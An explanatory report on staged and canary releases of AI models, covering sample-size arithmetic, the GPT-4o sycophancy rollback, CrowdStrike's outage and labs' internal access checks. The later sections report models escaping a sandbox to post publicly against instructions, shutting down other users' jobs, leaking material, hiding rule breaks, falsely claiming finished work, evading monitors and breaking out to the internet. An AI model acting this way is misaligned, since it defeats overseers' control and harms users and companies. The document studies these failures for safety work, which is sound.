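conversations, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, n is about 235,000. The team would expect about 24 failures in the control group and 47 in the canary.

The next table applies the same calculation to other changes. The times are for a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, with 1% going to the canary and another 1% to a control group.

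| Failure | Current version | Candidate | Conversations in each group | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,100 | Under 2 minutes |
| Harmful answer, doubled | 10 in 100,000 | 20 in 100,000 | 235,000 | Under 6 hours |
| Harmful answer, up by a fifth | 10 in 100,000 | 12 in 100,000 | 4.3 million | Just over 4 days |
| Very rare harmful answer, doubled | 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 23.5 million | About 24 days |

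Comparing crash rates can therefore give an answer within minutes, partly because software counts crashes automatically. Finding harmful answers requires grading the conversations. At a minute each, one full-time reviewer would take about four years to grade the 470,000 conversations in the second row, so the team will need an automated grader. If the grader wrongly flags another 50 conversations in every 100,000, the rates to compare become 60 and 70 per 100,000, and each group needs about a million conversations. Alternatively, people can read the 300 or so conversations that the grader flags in the original samples and discard the false alarms. These reviewers shouldn't know which group each conversation came from.

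Small canaries often show no significant difference. With 50,000 conversations in each group, a team would have at best about a one in four chance of detecting the doubling, so it should report the largest increase consistent with the data.

Failures that cluster in the same users raise the number here too. With five conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1 between them, it rises by 40%, to about 330,000.

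### Size, duration and harm

In the example, the canary causes about 24 more harmful answers than the current version would. A full release would cause 10,000 more every day, so the test is worth the harm if the team acts on the result. But if the canary stays on for two days while graders analyse the data, it causes about 200 extra harmful answers.

A canary with 0.1% of traffic takes ten times as long as one with 1% to collect the same number of conversations, and ordinary failures do about the same total harm in both. The smaller canary is safer if there is a sudden, severe fault, because a fault that engineers take an hour to notice affects about 4,200 conversations instead of 42,000. The longer run also covers nights and weekends. However, a team that releases a new version daily can't test each one for a week.

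Some faults take time to appear, however much traffic there is. One of Anthropic's three changes was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. A 30-minute canary would have missed the bug even with millions of new sessions, since none of them could have been idle for an hour.

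The team can expose fewer people to the candidate by grading more control conversations, which adds no risk for anyone. If it grades four control conversations for each canary conversation, the canary needs about 177,000 conversations instead of 235,000. The total to grade rises from 470,000 to about 880,000, which is reasonable when grading is cheap and the failures are serious.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

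Even a large enough canary can be misleading if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after a small live test went well. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

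OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the live test, a small number of users seemed to like the new version, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test results, and it released the update because users had responded well.

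*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), adds that people in the live test were more likely to return to this version daily. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about it. Both could be true if the team raised the problem outside that testing.

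The live test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger sample would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The training relied partly on the same kind of evidence, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

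Averages also hide harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A canary group of 10,000 people would include about seven such users, and the average rating would barely change even if the candidate were dangerous for all of them. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

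The full release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI. Users in the small test may have been less likely to notice it because they couldn't compare their experiences with each other. After the release, everyone had the same version, and people posted its most absurd answers online.

OpenAI then promised to block a release over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when live tests look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and let volunteers try some versions early and give feedback. Since it had not announced the April update in advance, it promised to explain even subtle changes.

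By August, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy directly in live tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early live tests of the main GPT-5 chat model, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users than with the latest GPT-4o, and 75% less common among paying users. An offline test showed a similar drop of about 64%. These relative figures don't show how common sycophancy still was, but they are much better evidence about it than users' approval.

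### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security monitor, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. The company released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own machines and then to early adopters. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new detection content, which tells the program what patterns to look for, did not go through these stages.

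On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out content meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. It crashed Windows computers that were online and running a recent version of Falcon. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the crash affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

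CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The definition for this type of content listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. In tests and earlier releases, the rule for the 21st field was a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The new content set a specific rule for that field. The program then tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its data and crashed the computer. A separate checking tool had approved the content because it was also designed for 21 values.

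CrowdStrike had relied partly on four earlier successful releases of this type of content. Those releases provided no evidence about a field that none of them had really used, just as a shadow run provides no evidence about a trigger that never occurs during the run.

A canary would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the content to a random 0.1% of the affected machines, about 8,500 would have crashed, probably within minutes. The team would have needed to count machines that stopped reporting, since a crashed computer may never send an error message. The company's sixth finding was that all such content should be released in stages. It added a canary test, followed by release to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step to collect data.

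Staging an update delays protection against fast-moving attackers, which is sometimes a good reason to hurry, but CrowdStrike describes the July release as part of regular operations. Cloudflare had similarly exempted its firewall rules from staging before its 2019 outage. Its network failed again in November 2025, for about two hours and ten minutes according to Cloudflare (2025), after a failed update to a machine-learning classifier that detects bots. An AI company could easily make the same mistake by staging new models carefully while sending new monitor thresholds or lists of banned phrases to everyone at once.

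### What rollback can undo

In the simplest case, the team rolls back by sending users to the old version, which it has kept running. *Canary Release* notes that this gets harder if the new version has changed a shared database, because both versions must then be able to use it. Software on people's own machines is even harder to roll back. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty content after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but it took until 29 July for about 99% of its Windows sensors to be back online. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), Falcon can now detect repeated crashes and put the computer into a safe mode.

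Even an online service may need a day to roll back a model. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, then began the rollback on Monday and took about 24 hours to complete it, to avoid causing new problems. A team should practise the rollback before the canary starts and measure how long it takes, because the candidate can do harm throughout that time.

The old version also has to be good enough to return to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to its late-March version, which was also too sycophantic, because the company didn't want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing the April update with that version might have shown that the update was worse, but not that both needed fixing.

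Rollback can't recall an email that an agent has sent, take back dangerous instructions that someone has copied, or undo a decision that a user made on the model's bad advice. If the old version takes over a conversation, it reads the candidate's answers as part of the history and may continue in the same direction. The team may need to start new conversations or remove notes that the candidate saved to a user's memory.

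Withdrawing a model can upset people who have become attached to it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that AI companies should give users at least several months to move to another model, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. A quick rollback doesn't allow that time, which gives teams another reason to find personality problems while few people have used the candidate.

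### Who goes first

Somebody has to be the first to use a new version, and a canary exposes fewer people than a full release. But those people, often without knowing it, take a risk that mostly benefits others. Random selection spreads that risk fairly if the company draws a new group for each release, rather than exposing the same few users to the faults in every new version.

Cloudflare now sends some changes to free customers first and to its most critical systems more slowly. This probably reduces total harm, since an outage at a hospital or bank can affect many people who never chose Cloudflare. But it puts the risk on customers who pay nothing and may have the least help when something breaks. CrowdStrike now lets customers decide where to take the risk by choosing different update schedules for test machines, ordinary workstations and critical systems. Volunteers have at least agreed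 to the risk, but they tend to be enthusiasts, and a model that suits them may be bad for someone in distress.

Leaving vulnerable people out of the canary protects them at first, but the company then learns nothing about how the candidate responds to them until everyone has it. It would be better to test the candidate on replayed conversations about mental health first, then include a few vulnerable users in the canary and have people check their conversations daily. The company can also compensate users for some harms. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits, which makes up for wasted work but would not compensate for an injury.

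Limiting a candidate to a small share of traffic gives little protection against some harms. Suppose 1% of accounts get a candidate monitor that is weak against requests about weapons. Someone who opens 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting at least one into the canary group (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one may be enough to cause harm. The team can avoid this by keeping the current monitor on for the canary group and blocking whatever either monitor flags. This causes more false alarms, but the team still learns how people react to the candidate's blocks. A candidate model with dangerous new abilities has no such backup, and choosing its first users at random could give those abilities to people the company knows nothing about.

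## How AI labs widen access to a new model in stages

AI companies usually choose who uses a new model first. Researchers work with an unfinished version, a small group tests it, and then most employees use it for their own work. The company may then offer it to selected partners before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI did something similar with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes from smallest to largest between February and November while it looked for signs of misuse.

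Each new group of users gives the model different tasks and different access, so each stage can reveal new faults and cause new kinds of harm.

| Step | Who uses the model | What the company can learn | What a failure can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research use | Training and testing teams, in isolated systems | What the model can do, and whether it cheats on tasks | Only the isolated systems, if the isolation holds |
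| Small test group | A few employees | Whether it has blatant faults | The testers' files and accounts |
| Staff use | Most employees, on real work | How it behaves in long tasks with real tools | The company's code, messages and servers |
| Chosen partners | Organisations the company has vetted | What experts can do with it in unfamiliar systems | The partners' systems, and anyone they could attack |
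| Public release | Anyone | Very rare faults, deliberate misuse and effects on vulnerable people | Potentially anyone |

Before the public release there is usually no control group, so the company learns mainly from complaints and what its monitors flag. Employees use a model heavily for programming but seldom turn to it in an emotional crisis, so a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy could go unnoticed through months of staff use.

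### Anthropic's 24-hour check

Anthropic used to give employees access to a new model as soon as it had done well enough on tests during training. Early versions could then work in coding tools with real access to company systems. Claude Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic added another step in February 2026. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a 24-hour period in which only a small group could use the model, and employees could not yet run it as an agent on their ordinary work. Anthropic added this period to reduce the risk of a misaligned model acting against it from inside the company's systems.

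Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They included:

- a larger version of Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, and a version of the model with its awareness of being tested suppressed
- tests of whether the model could evade safeguards or was hiding dangerous abilities
- a measure of how well it could reason without writing anything down
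- a replay of a week of real internal coding prompts, with a monitor checking the results
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal cryptographic keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to steal the keys or weights even under pressure, and in one test it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. There were also warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have done work that it hadn't. The team recommended going ahead, research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and employees got access on 24 February.

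The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, when employees were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single test job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version published an employee's technical material on a public website against the employee's wishes. In a few cases, an early version broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

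Anthropic is fairly confident that these were reckless attempts to finish a task and that the model had no hidden goal. But it acknowledges that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to employees.

### Why the check missed the worst behaviour

Anthropic gives three main reasons. Its automated auditor struggles to imitate very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that finding them takes many transcripts. A small test group can't do as wide a variety of work as the whole company, but a larger group would defeat the purpose of restricting access. The 24-hour limit also encouraged people to look for the most obvious failures.

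The rates Anthropic later found during staff use show how much the rarity mattered. They come from offline monitoring, in which an automated system reads logs after the work is done. The last column uses the 3/n rule to estimate how much clean material it would have taken to rule out each rate.

| Behaviour | Rate in staff use | Clean sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction to finish a task | Under 1 in 10,000 responses | At least 30,000 responses |
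| Giving helper agents more permissions than the user probably intended | Under 1 in 10,000 responses | At least 30,000 responses |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 2 in a million responses | At least 1.5 million responses |
| Moving confidential data without permission | Under 2 in a million responses | At least 1.5 million responses |
| Clear cover-ups | Under 1 in a million coding transcripts | At least 3 million transcripts |

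Suppose the week of replayed prompts produced 20,000 responses (an invented number). A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses would have an 86% chance of appearing at least once. One that occurs twice in a million would have a 4% chance, even if the replay were perfectly realistic and the monitor missed nothing.

Anthropic's rates also depend on what the monitor detected, and Anthropic warns that cover-ups could be more common in settings with more reason for them. The monitor detected no long-term strategic deception, but that behaviour would be the hardest for a monitor to detect.

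There had been a hint in training, where the model tried to get round limits on its internet access in about 1 in 2,000 episodes, always to complete its task, and succeeded in about 1 in 10,000. Anthropic had seen loosely similar behaviour before staff began using the model, but couldn't tell how it would carry over to real work.

A lower failure rate doesn't necessarily make a new model safer to use, either. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model at the time and also as probably its riskiest in this respect. It compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. In simple terms,

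expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × damage per failure

If the failure rate halves but employees give the model three times as many tasks and each failure does twice the damage, the expected harm triples. A replay of last month's tasks measures only the change in the failure rate, because employees gave those tasks to a less capable model.

Anthropic still considers the check worthwhile and plans to repeat it. That seems right, since it might well have caught a model willing to steal its own weights. The company wants to practise on earlier versions and run more tests inside the tools its employees use.

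### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had a similar surprise when it let a limited number of employees use, under monitoring, a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. This model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured.

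In one case, OpenAI had the model compete on a public benchmark for training small language models quickly. The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. Instead, it followed the benchmark's rules, which were to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leaked idea was useful and did no obvious harm, but closing the post would have been just as ineffective if the model had leaked customer data.

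Another problem was that OpenAI's safeguards checked actions one at a time. Over a long task, the model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and let users see more of what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it until the user has reviewed what happened.

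Before restoring limited access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious attempt to get round them.

The replay is a sensible test, but it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new failures. OpenAI had designed them with these incidents in mind, so it had the same problem as the Toronto researchers who tested their repaired kidney model on the data that had revealed the fault. OpenAI also notes that the model did not always repeat its misbehaviour in the replay. It published no numbers, so readers can't tell whether "considerably more" means half of the cases or nearly all.

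The severity judgements are open to question too. One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out, but a reviewer who considered what it would have done might have rated it as more serious.

A few weeks of limited use without a serious failure also add little evidence, because a long task counts as one trial even if it includes thousands of actions. Suppose 200 employees each ran five long tasks a week for four weeks, for a total of 4,000 tasks. Even if no task went seriously wrong, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious failures would be about one per 1,300 tasks.

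### Partners, then two versions of one model

Once employees have used a model, the company can give it to a few outside organisations. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. Instead, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity. This gave defenders a chance to fix weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic says its own safety policy did not require the restriction.

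Partners can show a company how useful a model is and how it behaves in unfamiliar systems. They reveal much less about misuse, because Anthropic chose partners it trusted. Small trials with outside partners brought no reports of serious misaligned behaviour, but this is only slightly reassuring, since it took far more extensive use inside Anthropic to find a few dozen incidents.

In June 2026, Anthropic moved to a split release with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, an approach it has continued in later versions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) explains that the two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has classifiers that block certain high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser restrictions in those areas, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. For version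 5.2, released in November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for Mythos through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

A split release gives most people access to a powerful model much sooner than a partner-only release would, but it makes public safety depend more on the recall of the classifiers monitoring the model. An outsider first had to get hold of Mythos Preview, whereas anyone can use Fable, which already has the dangerous abilities. Someone who gets past Fable's classifiers may have much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

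Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, accepting that they would block some harmless work. It also allowed all users to search source code for weaknesses. Anthropic therefore sets the boundary between the two versions by judgement and can move it without changing the model. A change to that boundary should get its own shadow run and canary, as a new monitor would.

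OpenAI also reserves some abilities for vetted users, through Daybreak for defensive cybersecurity and Rosalind for the life sciences.

### Reviews between steps

Releasing a model in stages is cautious only if someone can stop the release between stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

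OpenAI's main safeguard changes when a model moves from research to staff use. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It describes this move as a major change in risk, since the model can then reach the internet, Slack, and the company's source code and internal systems. Isolation can no longer be the main safeguard, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, classifiers and monitoring.

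Before that move, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying past coding tasks with Deployment Simulation. It applies the same biological and cyber misuse classifiers that it uses for the public. By default, employees who use Codex must also have an automatic reviewer that sends risky actions back to them. OpenAI monitors all use of the most advanced models at this stage, with particular attention to data leaving the company.

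Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and probes the model with automated attacks. Outside organisations test the most capable models. Staff also review the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. This review makes good use of evidence that would otherwise go unused, although it can only reveal problems that caused an alert.

An incident in September shows that a lab can notice a problem quickly and still be slow to stop it. A model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the work. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't include the time people take to decide, so OpenAI also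 halts work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

Similarly, under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before it publicly launches a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds. That version also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

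All these reviews leave the final decision with the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. People who would lose from a delay therefore help decide whether to delay. Setting the standard before seeing the results makes it harder for them to adjust the standard to fit the results, as it does in a shadow run.

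### Whether staff use is already too much exposure

Employees may be the most dangerous audience for a misaligned model, though staged access usually treats them as a safe first one. They give the model access to the company's code, security systems and future models. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outsiders' use of its models "unlikely compared with internal usage" for the kinds of misalignment it knows about or that appear only in certain contexts.

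Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers often got access too late, seeing only the finished model shortly before its public release. By then, a misaligned model could already have run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company or tampered with its successor's training.

A model can cause harm even before staff use it. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model that the company never planned to release got past the controls separating it from the internet. It broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had classed the test as research, where isolation was the main protection. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

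The companies and government testers have since turned their attention to earlier stages of development. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now emerge during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in some training while the company strengthened its research systems and monitoring. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI admits that it will be difficult to make this documentation as rigorous as that in aviation or nuclear power.

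Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, raised another objection in July 2026. He argued that when a company finds a problem, monitoring the model does not cure its misalignment. If a monitor blocks nine out of ten harmful actions, incidents fall by 90%, but the model is just as likely to attempt them. If a later version got better at avoiding the monitor, the incidents would return.

OpenAI retrained its long-running model as well as monitoring it, and reports that better results on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. A team can check whether retraining changed the model's inclination to act unsafely by counting the unsafe actions it attempts as well as those it completes. If blocked attempts stay common after retraining, the safer behaviour comes mostly from the monitor.

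Iterative deployment means releasing a model gradually and learning from each step. The companies' best argument for it is that tests can't anticipate everything. In the two cases above, careful people tested the models and still missed important failures, which they found because employees were using the models under supervision. A company that waited for a perfect test would either never release a model or release it to everyone without evidence from supervised use.

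But this argument works only if the company can recover from the first serious failure. It can recover from losing a batch of test jobs, but it can't take back a stolen copy of the model's weights. A company can limit the damage by first giving the model copies of the company's code, passwords that expire quickly and accounts that can't change anything important. These limits also make the work less realistic, so some failures will appear only when the company grants full access. It seems best to expand both the model's permissions and its number of users in steps.

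### Outside evaluators inside the companies

AI companies can respond to the complaint that they judge themselves by letting outsiders watch. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

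Access like this can produce disagreements that an internal review might never make public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But it thought the models might plausibly already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

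Readers still have to take much on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, a broader scope than the categories in the October announcement. METR could still share its main conclusions freely and disclose the fact that material had been removed.

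Ordinary testing before a release gives outsiders less to work with. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) based its conclusions on access to the model through Anthropic's API and some information from the company. METR recorded its conclusions on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the public announcement, and Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the summary. METR believed the model probably could not fully automate AI research. It tested an early version, so the test couldn't count as a final check on the released version.

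OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is more restricted and involves four organisations:

| Evaluator | Main task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Investigate whether models try to undermine oversight, including during staff use |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases its monitors missed |
| Transluce | Review how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work |
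| Goodfire | Study the inside of models to help OpenAI find problems in training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. This part of the programme is the most relevant to staged access because Apollo will examine evidence from internal use as well as from tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo explaining that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

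Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outsiders. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety research group. She points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

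The limits matter most for models that only employees use. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will have access to at least one such model for six weeks but can't publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. If Transluce found a serious problem while only staff were using the model, the people overseeing OpenAI would learn of it, but the public might not until OpenAI released the model or disclosed the problem.

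Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. The comparison is useful, but it makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can say publicly that Anthropic is moving too fast, but it cannot stop the next step.

### What European and Californian rules require

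Two sets of rules already affect these decisions, though neither sets a fixed sequence of steps. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing, releasing or using it only if they judge those risks acceptable. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time they put it on the market.

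The code lists staged access as one example of a safety measure. A company could limit access to vetted users at first, then expand it based on monitoring after release. But it doesn't have to stage access if it has other adequate safety measures.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is more explicit about use inside a company. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively themselves. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Developers must send the state a summary of any assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

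SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Most of the reckless actions described above probably wouldn't qualify, since they were neither clearly deceptive nor close to catastrophic.

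OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risk using test results, experience with models already in use, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but describes its approach to harmful manipulation as still at an early stage.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer and colleagues explain that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. They argue that California still needs stronger independent assessment and enough information about serious incidents. The law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Under these rules, a company could still move a model from a small test group to most of its staff after one day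 if it had followed its own framework and judged the risk acceptable.
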